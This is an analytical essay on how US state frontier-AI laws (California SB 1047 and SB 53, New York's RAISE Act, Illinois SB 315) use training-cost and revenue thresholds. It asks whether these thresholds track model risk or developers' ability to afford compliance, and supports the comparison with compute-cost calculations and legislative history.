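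Appenzeller and Perault's main example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained one of its own open models to reason and collected its reasoning traces, the step-by-step working the model writes out before an answer. It then used about a million of these traces to fine-tune Llama-70B, a model that Meta had built and published. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000. Producing the traces very likely cost millions, and all of Meta's and DeepSeek's research and development behind the two models would come closer to $1 billion.

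A rough calculation suggests that the first figure is about the right size, though a little low. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token. At the rental price of $2.74 an hour used earlier, $1,000 buys about 5 × 10^20 operations, enough for about 1,250 tokens in each of a million traces. Reasoning traces are often longer than that, so the run may have cost a few thousand dollars. Either way, the possible figures for the model's cost differ by a factor of several hundred thousand.

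For the risk rationale, this is the same difficulty that fine-tuned open-weight models pose. The answer is easier under the capacity rationale. A threshold meant to measure ability to pay should count only what the developer itself spent, because Meta's spending on Llama doesn't help another company pay its lawyers. Likewise, the startup in the $10 million example has shown only that it can find $10 million. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would also mostly exclude spending on the original model, though for other reasons. A drafter who cares about both rationales faces a conflict, because the risk rationale favours counting inherited work and the capacity rationale favours leaving it out.

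The same reasoning resolves Appenzeller's puzzle about two companies that have each spent $55 million, then merge and cross a $100 million threshold. The merged company has the resources of both, so covering it makes sense if the threshold is meant to identify developers that can afford to comply.

Appenzeller and Perault also estimate that as much as 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. They conclude that a $100 million threshold could cover small companies once it includes this earlier work. That follows, since a final run of only $10 million could then be enough to reach the threshold. But if the law counts only the final run, their estimate supports the opposite conclusion. A developer whose final run costs $100 million may have spent as much as $1 billion in total, and could probably afford to write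 a safety framework.

### Replies on behalf of training cost

The simplest reply is that a company able to raise $100 million can raise $101.5 million. Founders can estimate the training cost before the run starts, so they know the law will cover them and can include compliance in what they ask of investors. The startup with $10 million left is in a bad position mostly because it planned badly. *SB 53 FAQs*, a defence of an earlier version of California's SB 53, puts the cost of a run of 10^26 operations in the "high tens of millions" of dollars, which it says is prohibitively expensive for early-stage startups. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version says the Attorney General could have updated the definition so that it applied to "well-resourced large developers".

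Appenzeller would answer that compliance takes people as well as money. If the RAISE bill required between 1,070 and 2,810 hours of work in its first year, and a full-time employee works about 2,000, compliance would use 8 to 20 percent of a seven-person company's working time. The company could hire consultants instead. At $148 an hour, Rinehart's rate for cybersecurity consultants, even 2,810 hours would cost about $416,000, less than half a percent of a $100 million training run. Consultants can do most of the writing and filing, but not all of the work, because only the engineers know how the model was trained and where it tends to fail.

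Delay would cost much more than paperwork. Appenzeller describes these startups as running a foot race that the fastest company wins. If a company spends $10 million a month and an audit holds up its release for a month, the delay costs it $10 million, more than six times the illustrative compliance cost. Neither the burden ratio nor any of the estimates above includes this cost. A law that requires a developer to publish a document on the day of release needn't cause any delay, but a law that requires an outside audit before release could.

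Transformer argues more broadly that narrow thresholds reduce the burden of regulation. Replacing them with measurements of each model's dangerous capabilities, as some critics want, would require every developer to run expensive tests on every new model, which would put many startups out of business. A threshold that rises over time would instead limit mandatory testing to a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The article defends compute thresholds and considers spending a poorer guide to performance. But because compute and cost are correlated, it says compute thresholds ensure that testing falls only on "those who can afford it".

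The numbers in Rinehart give some support to this. California's new privacy rules apply to businesses because of how they use data, and require many that handle personal information to carry out risk assessments. The state's economists estimated 120 hours of work per business in the first year and, in their highest scenario, 52,326 businesses. The total is about 6.3 million hours, more than a thousand times the 5,000 hours that the federal government expected from its reporting rule for frontier AI. The comparison shows how much total work a narrow threshold saves, but not which set of rules is better, since they protect people from different things. It also weakens the case for regulating only the use of AI, as Appenzeller and Perault propose for companies of every size. An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on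 models, and often much more so.

Transformer's reply is a good answer to people who would have no threshold at all. It doesn't help much in choosing between training cost and revenue, since a threshold based on either would exempt nearly everyone.

### Revenue by the same standard

Appenzeller and Perault favour revenue over training cost as a threshold because revenue comes later in a company's life. A company must release a product and persuade people to pay for it before it takes in a lot of money, and by then it usually has accountants and lawyers. It can also spend current revenue on compliance, whereas training cost is money already spent. Revenue is easier to calculate too, because a company has to work it out anyway.

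They admit that the level matters. A Colorado proposal would have set the threshold at $5 million, where the illustrative compliance cost would take 30 percent of revenue. They also mention a Texas proposal of $100 billion and the $550 billion cutoff in a congressional bill on the market power of large technology companies. Thresholds that high would protect startups, but they would also exempt an AI company with $50 billion in revenue, which would spend only 0.003 percent of its revenue on the same $1.5 million cost. Inability to pay can't justify exempting that company. Such a high threshold makes more sense as a way to limit regulation to the company's largest competitors.

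Some startups have large revenues before they hire lawyers. In a16z's conversation, Appenzeller describes a company that reached an annual run rate of $500 million after about 15 months of sales, with only tens of employees. Perault objects that under SB 53 such a company would have the same duties as Google, which has more than 100,000 employees. He says a legislator might reply that a company with this much revenue can make one of its employees general counsel and hire outside firms for the rest. He calls this fair, but still thinks the company would be at a disadvantage.

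The example is weaker than it sounds. A run rate is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, but SB 53 looks at revenue in the preceding calendar year. If the company's sales grew steadily from zero to $42 million a month over those 15 months, it took in about $300 million in the last twelve, well short of the threshold. The law would probably not apply to it until the following year, which would leave it many months to hire a lawyer. The heavier duties also apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a small team selling a product built on someone else's model would owe none of them.

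A company can have high revenue and no profit. Appenzeller and Perault acknowledge that because training is so expensive, "even substantial revenue numbers could send an inaccurate signal" about what a company can spare. A company that takes in $500 million a year and spends $1.2 billion loses $700 million, and it survives only as long as investors are willing to cover the loss. But spending another $1.5 million on compliance would raise its costs by only about 0.1 percent, so if it failed, the safety framework would not be the reason. The lack of profit therefore hardly matters at a threshold of $500 million. It matters a great deal at $5 million, because the same expense would increase the loss of a company with that revenue and $8 million in costs by half.

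High revenue is therefore good evidence that a developer can afford to comply, but the more important problem is that low revenue is poor evidence that it can't. A laboratory with no product and several billion dollars from investors has no revenue, yet it could pay for compliance with the interest on that money. A training-cost threshold would cover this laboratory if it had trained an expensive model. But it would also cover a startup that had spent nearly all its money on training, which a revenue threshold would exclude if the startup had little revenue.

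### Cash and funding

The most direct way to identify developers that can afford to comply is to measure the money they have now. Cash in the bank would distinguish a startup with $10 million left from a laboratory with billions. Funding raised is a cruder measure, but it would still identify a well-funded laboratory with no product, which a revenue threshold would miss.

The state laws use neither, and drafters have some practical reasons to avoid them. Cash changes quickly. A startup that raises $200 million in January and spends $15 million a month has $20 million left in December, so whether it passes a $100 million threshold depends on the date of the test. Averaging over the year would help but require more paperwork. Companies can also control how much cash they hold. An investor can promise $200 million and pay it in instalments, or provide computing time instead of money, and a parent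 company can keep the cash in its own accounts and pay the laboratory's bills as they arrive. The law would then need rules about promised funding, computing credits and affiliates. A cash test would also encourage developers to hold smaller reserves, which seems at odds with the purpose of a safety law.

Funding raised is more stable and harder to disguise, but as a lifetime total it has the same flaw as lifetime training costs. A company that raised $1 billion over eight years may have already spent all of it. Counting only the last two years would be better, though it would miss a company that funds itself from profits, borrows, or belongs to a richer company. Private companies also often don't publish what they have raised, whereas revenue is a standard item in accounts that an outside auditor may already check.

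These problems are a reason not to rely on funding alone, but a drafter could use it alongside revenue. A test that applied to any frontier developer with either $500 million in revenue or $500 million raised in the past two years would cover the laboratory without a product and still exempt most startups. The proposed California ballot measure described earlier counts capital raised, but a laboratory with no revenue would be covered only if it also met another threshold, such as market valuation or research spending, as one that had raised billions probably would.

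## What the $100 million condition in California's SB 1047 was for

Statutes rarely explain their thresholds, so a reader who wants to know which rationale is behind a dollar figure has to infer it. Five signs help:

| Sign | Points to the risk rationale | Points to the capacity rationale |
|---|---|---|
| What sponsors and committees say | Expensive models are dangerous | Small developers couldn't bear the burden |
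| How the figure combines with other conditions | Alternative test: passing the dollar figure is enough | Joint test with compute: the dollar figure can only remove developers |
| Who may change it, and by what criterion | An agency that follows evidence about dangerous models | Only the legislature, or an automatic adjustment for inflation |
| Who is exempt by status | Nobody | Universities, non-profits or small businesses, whatever their models can do |
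| Which duties depend on it | Duties that matter only if the model is dangerous | Costly duties such as audits, while cheap ones apply more widely |

Any of these signs can mislead. Politicians choose arguments to suit their audience, and drafters may adjust dollar figures for inflation out of habit. Legislators concerned with risk may also choose a joint test to be surer that every covered model is dangerous, accepting that the law will miss a larger number of dangerous models. The inference is safer when several signs support it.

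State Senator Scott Wiener, California SB 1047's author, added the $100 million condition partway through the debate and explained it publicly.

### Two joint tests

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined two kinds of "covered model". The first was a newly trained model that used more than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The second was a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million.

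Under both tests, a model had to meet a compute threshold and a dollar threshold, so the dollar figures could only shorten the list of covered models. The dollar figures also count only spending on computing. Foley (2024), a law firm's guide to the bill, notes that a developer close to the threshold could spend more on better training data and get a more accurate model without crossing it. If the drafters had wanted to use spending to detect dangers that a compute count misses, they would have included spending on data and let spending alone trigger the law.

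### Why Wiener added the condition

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 without a cost condition. According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on the bill's campaign site, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "and other models with similar capabilities". A model could therefore qualify on capability alone, which suited the risk rationale because the bill would have covered a cheap model that performed as well as an expensive one.

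The $100 million figure was used to describe training costs before it became a condition in the bill. Wiener's office said in a statement published by the California Senate that systems at the 10^26 threshold "would cost over $100,000,000 to train". The version of the bill that the Senate passed in May, by 32 votes to 1, had no cost condition.

Opposition grew as the bill moved to the Assembly, including from TechNet, a technology trade association; the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back; and partners at Andreessen Horowitz. At a town hall event reported in Transformer's *Wiener*, the senator announced that a covered model would now have to exceed the compute threshold and cost at least $100 million. By 5 June, the bill included the cost condition and no longer included the clause about similar capabilities.

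The best documented of three explanations for the change is that Wiener wanted to reassure startups. "We're not looking to cover startups," he told the town hall, and he said he wanted the bill to be "light touch". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the June amendments as an attempt to weigh regulation against compliance costs, and reports that he defended the bill's focus on "well-resourced developers".

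Another explanation is that he wanted to show how few companies the bill affected. Ari Kagan, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, told the same audience that it applied to "an extraordinarily small number of companies" that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But the compute threshold already limited the bill to very few companies. According to Foley, no existing model had reached 10^26 operations that summer. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used an estimated 5 × 10^25, and a run of 10^26 would have cost roughly $100 million. So at the time, the new condition excluded almost nobody whom the old one would have covered. It mainly made the bill easier to understand, since far more people have some idea of how much $100 million is than of how much 10^26 operations is.

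The last explanation is that computing might eventually become cheap enough for small companies to afford 10^26 operations, and a threshold based only on compute would then cover them. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) raised this worry in an August letter to Wiener, calling it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. The firm compared the thresholds to the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone.

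The firm's worry was out of date for newly trained models, because the dollar condition takes models out of the law as prices fall, which is the opposite of how a compute threshold works. The firm had a better case on fine-tuning, where the version of the bill it criticised had only a compute figure. But its evidence was wrong, because it counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, and that figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. No such model existed.

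The letter also called the $100 million condition "largely meaningless", because many AI startups had received well over that amount from investors to pay for training. But the condition applied to the cost of computing for one model, not to a company's total funding. A startup that raised $150 million and trained three models at $40 million each would not have been covered.

These explanations are compatible. Wiener was promising to leave startups alone, and the condition would have helped him keep that promise if prices fell. He doesn't seem to have argued that a 10^26 model costing $90 million would be safer than one costing $110 million.

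### Who could change the figures

The rule for updating SB 1047's compute thresholds is the clearest evidence that they were meant to track risk. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have revised the two compute figures every year so that the definition covered models posing "significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms". (Critical harms were mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave.) The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models that turned out to be dangerous.

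*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the bill, states that the agency "cannot change the monetary thresholds". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed letting the agency update the compute figures. The committee wrote that only future legislation could change the $100 million threshold.

The committee also defended the two conditions differently, using the risk rationale for the compute figure and the capacity rationale for the dollar figure. When it discussed danger, it wrote that the bill assumes advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold". It cited the cost condition to show that the requirements "are not onerous", and it assured readers that the bill wouldn't create "exorbitant costs for startups".

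According to the analysis, the legislature might have to change the cost threshold if the price of a training run of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

The same analysis argued that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm, and offered the update power as the remedy. But lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have had almost no effect, because a run of that size costs about $19 million at the $2.74 an hour used earlier, well below the $100 million condition. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill and writes as thezvi, concluded that the agency could in practice raise the compute thresholds but not lower them. This was a serious flaw in a bill about catastrophic risk, since the agency could not have responded to evidence that cheaper models were dangerous.

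Beginning in 2026, the bill would have automatically adjusted its dollar figures each year by the California Consumer Price Index, to the nearest $100. That index tracks household prices such as food and rent, so the adjustment would have kept the threshold at the same real amount of money, but not at the same level of capability. That makes sense if the aim is to identify developers of a certain size. It is weaker evidence of that aim than the update rule, though, because the bill applied the same adjustment to the $500 million in its definition of critical harm.

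### The break-even price

The effect of the dollar condition is easiest to see at the price where a 10^26 model would have dropped out of the bill:

break-even price = $100 million ÷ chip-hours needed

The run takes about 69 million chip-hours by the earlier estimate for an H100, so it costs $100 million when a chip rents for about $1.44 an hour. Suppose two companies train the same model, with slightly more than 10^26 operations, a few months apart. The first rents chips at $1.50 an hour, so its run costs about $104 million and the bill applies. The second rents them at $1.40 and spends about $97 million, so the bill does not apply, although its model is equally dangerous.

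Inflation would have raised the threshold, and with it the break-even price. After five years of 3 percent inflation, the threshold would have been about $116 million, and a model trained with 10^26 operations would no longer have been covered if compute cost $1.67 an hour.

The result also depends on how efficiently the chips run. At the faster rate implied by Heim and Koessler's estimate, a 10^26 run needs about 39 million chip-hours and the break-even price is about $2.57 per chip-hour. The bill didn't specify a type of chip or how to treat idle chip time, and left the developer to make a reasonable assessment, so a developer near the threshold would have had some room to choose the answer.

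In 2024, Mowshowitz was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, a run of that size on H100s would still have cost more than that at either speed, though newer chips might bring the cost below it. The bill's coverage would have depended on chip rental prices, which nobody predicted well.

As computing prices fell, the dollar condition would have exempted models trained with 10^26 operations without any evidence that they were harmless. One possible defense is that by the time 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the leading companies would presumably be training far larger models, and any new danger would appear in those first. The committee made a similar point when it wrote that testing 10^26 models might make no sense in a world with models of 10^28 or 10^29. But the agency could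 already have exempted the smaller models by raising the compute figure once it had evidence that they were harmless.

The price effect makes much more sense as protection for small developers. At $0.50 an hour, a 10^26 run would cost about $35 million, which a much smaller company could raise. The illustrative compliance cost of $1.5 million would be more than 4 percent of that training budget, compared with 1.5 percent of a $100 million budget. The condition would have kept compliance costs from growing as a share of training spending.

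### The $10 million line for fine-tuning

The June version of the bill made anyone who fine-tuned a model responsible for the result if they used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. The committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, and Wiener added the $10 million condition in August. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he did so to protect open-source development, and no government agency could have changed the figure.

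Neither number is a plausible measure of danger, because a little fine-tuning can change a model a lot. The committee calculated that OpenAI's models begin to behave differently after about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning. According to a leaked and possibly unreliable figure, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. The committee concluded that there was a "clear disconnect" between the threshold and the point at which a safe model could become unsafe.

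The fine-tuning threshold was meant to determine who was responsible for an adapted model. A company whose fine-tuning exceeded it took on a developer's duties, while supporters of the bill explained that the original developer remained responsible for anything below it. This fits the ability-to-comply rationale, since the original developer had already spent more than $100 million on computing, while the company adapting the model might be tiny.

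The final wording may not have achieved this. It makes the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy, as a "covered model derivative", if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This looks like a drafting error, because it contradicts the supporters' account and would have left the cheapest modifications unregulated.

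The $10 million condition would also have mattered only at very low prices. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 21 million chip-hours, which costs about $57 million at $2.74 an hour and would cost less than $10 million only if rents fell below about $0.48. The condition assured startups worried about the future that the agency could not regulate anyone who spent less than $10 million, even if computing became cheap or the agency lowered the compute threshold.

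### Exemptions and duties

The bill did not exempt startups, non-profits or universities as such, but it proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster, for academic researchers and startups. Its definition of a "person" included individuals, corporations and "any other nongovernmental organization", which left out government bodies and perhaps public universities.

Because the bill had no exemptions based on a developer's status, the dollar condition was the only protection for small developers, and it was imperfect. Suppose a non-profit laboratory with almost no money receives free use of chips that would rent for $120 million, and trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would have covered the laboratory, because it valued computing at market prices whatever the developer paid. A threshold based on ability to comply would exempt it.

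The bill's duties, which all depended on the same definition of a covered model, are the best evidence against reading the $100 million condition purely as a concession to small developers. Some were expensive, such as annual independent audits and a written safety protocol that the developer had to keep testing against. But the bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer might need staff or lawyers to find out whether its model posed such a risk, but it wouldn't necessarily need them to obey the prohibition. If a ten-person company knows that its model will help people make biological weapons, it can refrain from releasing it as easily as Google can.

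If the drafters had strictly followed the capacity rationale, they would have applied the prohibition to everyone above the compute threshold and kept the audits for richer developers. Instead, the $100 million condition exempted developers below it from both. The committee's claim that the requirements weren't onerous makes this exemption harder to defend, because lighter duties give less reason to exempt anyone.

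The penalties also depended on training cost. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest newly trained model the bill covered, those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million. Linking fines to training cost makes them larger for bigger developers, but it has the weakness described in the last section. The startup that raised $110 million and spent $100 million on training could have lost all its remaining money to a single fine.

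### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that a key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He thought SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system even when people used it for the most basic functions.

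Both objections treat cost and compute as measures of risk. Newsom didn't mention that the cost condition might be meant to spare small developers, or discuss whether they could afford to comply.

Wiener had defended the bill by arguing that its $100 million and $10 million conditions would exempt most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). After the veto, the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that it makes sense to hold the costliest models to separate rules, partly because this makes it easier for startups and small firms to enter the market. Mowshowitz added that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier of the bill's "chilling effect", which Mowshowitz took to mean its effect on small developers, and was now rejecting the bill because it left them out. Both doubted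 that Newsom would have signed a broader bill.

Supporters could answer this objection for the compute figure by defending it as a filter. Above that figure, a developer had to test its model for a narrow set of extreme risks, and Kagan said that the precautions after that would be "proportional to the amount of risk you're seeing". The bill therefore did take actual risks into account, but only for models above the figure. The filter became stricter when the committee removed an option in an earlier version that let developers avoid most of the duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The committee removed it partly because developers had to certify a model before training it.

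The dollar condition can't be defended as a filter for deciding which models to test, because it would have let a model trained with 10^26 operations go untested once computing became cheap enough. Newsom was right that the threshold could mislead people, although he misunderstood its purpose. Protecting small developers is a reason to exempt them, but exempting them doesn't make their models less dangerous.

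Newsom's alternative, judging every system by its actual risks, would require someone to test the small, specialised models too. If their developers had to do it, the cost would fall on the companies that Wiener was trying to protect. The state could do the testing itself, but Newsom didn't propose that in his veto message.

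## New York, California and Illinois: from training cost to company revenue

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). All three laws now impose their heaviest duties only on developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York first passed a training-cost test much like SB 1047's, then dropped it within a year.

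The purpose of the dollar figure is easier to work out in these laws than in SB 1047. Each law imposes some duties on every developer above the compute threshold and others only on developers that also exceed the revenue threshold. Of the five signs applied to SB 1047, the difference between these two sets of duties is the most useful here, though California's legislative record also helps.

### New York's test of training cost

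New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. An amended draft from the New York State Legislature, S. 6953-A, which the Legislature revised once more before the vote, defined a "frontier model" in two ways:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million;
- a smaller model with similar capabilities that someone made by distilling a model of that kind.

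The duties fell on any "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. As in SB 1047, developers would have valued the computing at average cloud prices.

The last two figures mattered only for developers of distilled models, because anyone who trained a frontier model from scratch had already spent more than $100 million on it and so met both conditions. Suppose a startup spends $6 million distilling another company's frontier model. Its product is a frontier model, but the startup isn't a large developer, and it would have to make seventeen such models, at a total cost of $102 million, before it had any duties. A company that trained the original model for $150 million and then distilled a small version for $500,000 would have duties for both.

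The definition therefore used both rationales. The clause on distilled models followed the risk rationale, since it covered a cheap model on the ground that it had the abilities of an expensive one. The $100 million total followed the capacity rationale, because it limited the duties to developers who had spent a lot, however capable the startup's copy might be. The total had no time limit, a feature Perault criticises in thresholds of this kind. But it counted only spending on frontier models, so a startup that trained ordinary models for a decade would never have reached it.

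Several duties in the draft make sense only if the model is dangerous. A large developer could not release a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The draft defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons or crimes committed by the AI. If a developer sold all its rights in a model, the buyer took over the duties, regardless of how much the buyer had spent. A developer who planned a training run large enough to qualify also had to write a safety protocol before starting it. That last duty needs a threshold that a developer can estimate in advance, such as training cost.

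As first introduced, the New York State Legislature's *A. 6453* required a developer to report each year its total spending on computing for frontier models, and it capped fines at 5 percent of that total for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. S. 6953-A replaced the percentages with $10 million and $30 million. The fixed amounts equal the percentages for a developer that has spent $200 million and are higher for one that has spent less, so the smallest developer the bill covered faced a maximum first fine of $10 million instead of $5 million. A drafter concerned mainly with what developers could afford would have kept the percentages.

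### How California arrived at $500 million

Until July 2025, SB 53 covered anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said it was adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

This states the capacity rationale outright, but the committee's fuller explanation is muddled. It starts from a warning by Bommasani and colleagues that compute is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate and may work best as an easily applied initial filter. The committee wrote that it was adding a revenue test "in response to these concerns". But the warning was about risk, and a revenue test does nothing to find the dangerous models that compute misses. Bommasani and colleagues had also advised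 against generic tests based on company size. The committee took the $100 million figure from Anthropic, which had mentioned it nine days earlier in a proposal for transparency rules, and didn't relate it to any estimate of compliance costs.

One rule in the July bill gave ability to comply priority over evidence of danger. From 2027 the Attorney General would have updated the definition of a covered developer every year. If the Attorney General found that "less well-resourced developers" might create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the Legislature a report with a proposal for dealing with them, but he could not have added them to the definition without a new law. Wiener and his colleagues had evidently considered a poor developer with a dangerous model and decided that evidence of danger would not be enough to bring it under the law automatically.

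By September the bill was much narrower. Legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these changes in a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, and said they were made "to address opposition concerns".

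Affordability doesn't explain the higher threshold well. At the illustrative compliance cost of $1.5 million a year, the smallest company with the full set of duties would have paid 1.5 percent of its revenue under the July threshold and pays 0.3 percent under the September one. The same round of amendments also made the duties cheaper, so a threshold meant to keep the cost below a fixed share of revenue should have fallen. The committee doesn't claim to have calculated the figure, and $500 million was most likely a political concession in a debate about burdens on business.

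The September bill was stricter in one respect. Under the July version, a developer below the revenue threshold would have had no duties, even with a model above 10^26 operations. The September version calls it a "frontier developer" and gives it a short list of duties. The rest apply only to a "large frontier developer" with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer with $50 million in revenue therefore went from no duties to the short list, and one with $300 million went from the full set to the short list. The committee explained that this put the more stringent duties on "the better-resourced large frontier developers" and kept a baseline for other frontier developers.

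Trade associations that still wanted changes, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, objected that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies can build risky models, and gave DeepSeek as their example. They are right about small companies, but the example doesn't support the point. DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million to train one of its models, which would buy roughly 3 × 10^24 operations at the rental price used earlier, about a thirtieth of the threshold. If that figure is anywhere near right, the model would be exempt under the compute test even if the revenue test were removed. The associations also wrote that the bill applied only to models from companies with $500 million in revenue, which overlooks the baseline duties.

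Anthropic used both rationales in a single sentence of its letter of support. It praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which it said were "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not face unnecessary burdens. The first reason can't justify the revenue test, because that test only matters to a company that has already trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations.

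### Who can change the Californian definitions

The September amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to change the scope of the law. Instead, from 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how the Legislature should update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, and consider standards elsewhere.

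SB 1047 would have let an agency revise only its compute figures. Under SB 53, the department reviews both the compute and revenue figures but can change neither. The committee's reasons for the review were all about risk. It expected that developers might soon need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, and it wanted the department to be free to suggest criteria based on capabilities. It gave no comparable reason for revisiting the revenue figure. The definition, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces from the state's code, has no adjustment for inflation.

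### New York adopts the Californian test

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and New York amended it on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, A. 9449, repeals and replaces the whole article that the Legislature had passed. The definitions of a frontier developer and a large frontier developer in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word.

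The replacement dropped training cost, so the price of renting chips no longer affects who is covered. It also dropped much of what followed from the risk rationale, including the prohibition on releasing dangerous models, the clause on distilled models and the rule that passed the duties to a buyer. The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Legislature found that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the new definitions tie the act's heavier duties to the developer's revenue. Two companies could train identical models, and only the one with revenue above the threshold would have to assess whether its model could cause a catastrophe.

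### The university exemption

Under S. 6953-A, accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. The exemption made little difference, because a university would have needed to spend more than $100 million on computing to be covered without it. The Californian committee noted that universities lack computing power on that scale, which is why SB 53 includes plans for a public cluster, CalCompute.

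The switch to a revenue threshold made the university exemption more important. A large private university with a hospital can take in several billion dollars a year from tuition, patients and grants, all of which count toward gross revenue. If it trained one model above 10^26 operations, perhaps on donated chips, it would be a large frontier developer, in the same class as Google. The replacement text prevents this by excluding accredited colleges and universities in New York State from the entire act when they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing for researchers.

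Neither danger nor ability to comply justifies this exemption well. The university in the example could easily afford a safety framework, and having professors train a model doesn't make it safer. The best argument from risk is that a model kept for research reaches fewer users than a commercial product, but the exemption also covers released models. The new wording also covers only universities in New York, so a Massachusetts university with the same model and income would have to comply if the model operated in New York. The exemption is most likely meant to protect research, especially the state's own, which is a respectable aim but unrelated to either rationale.

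California's definitions include no such exemption. The University of California registered its support for SB 53 anyway.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois adopted California's existing test. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026), the state Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2026 after four floor amendments, the first of which replaced the entire text, and the General Assembly completed its passage on 29 May. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as modelled in significant part on the laws of California and New York.

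This makes the $500 million figure weak evidence of what Illinois legislators thought about either rationale. They had a reason to copy it even if they would have chosen another number, because a shared figure lets a company that operates in all three states work out its status only once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Governor JB Pritzker presented the law in similar terms when he signed it, complaining that Congress had failed to act and warning against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability, according to the Daily Herald.

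The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an annual audit. From 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The wording of this duty closely resembles a sentence in New York's S. 6953-A, down to the 90 days, but New York's draft based the audit requirement on what the developer had spent on computing, while Illinois bases it on revenue. Revenue fits the capacity rationale better, since the company will pay the auditor out of current income.

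Illinois also words the compute test differently, which could matter to small companies. All three laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold. Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it with 10^24 more. The result is a frontier model, but in California and New York a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so the startup appears to have no obligations. The Illinois definition covers anyone who trains "a frontier model using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and it is less clear whether the startup must have supplied that computing power. The Californian wording excludes compute used by earlier developers, as it should under the capacity rationale, even though it appears in the half of the definition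 that is supposed to track risk.

### Which duties depend on revenue

The table shows which test triggers each main duty. "Both" means the duty applies only to a developer that meets both the compute and revenue tests.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
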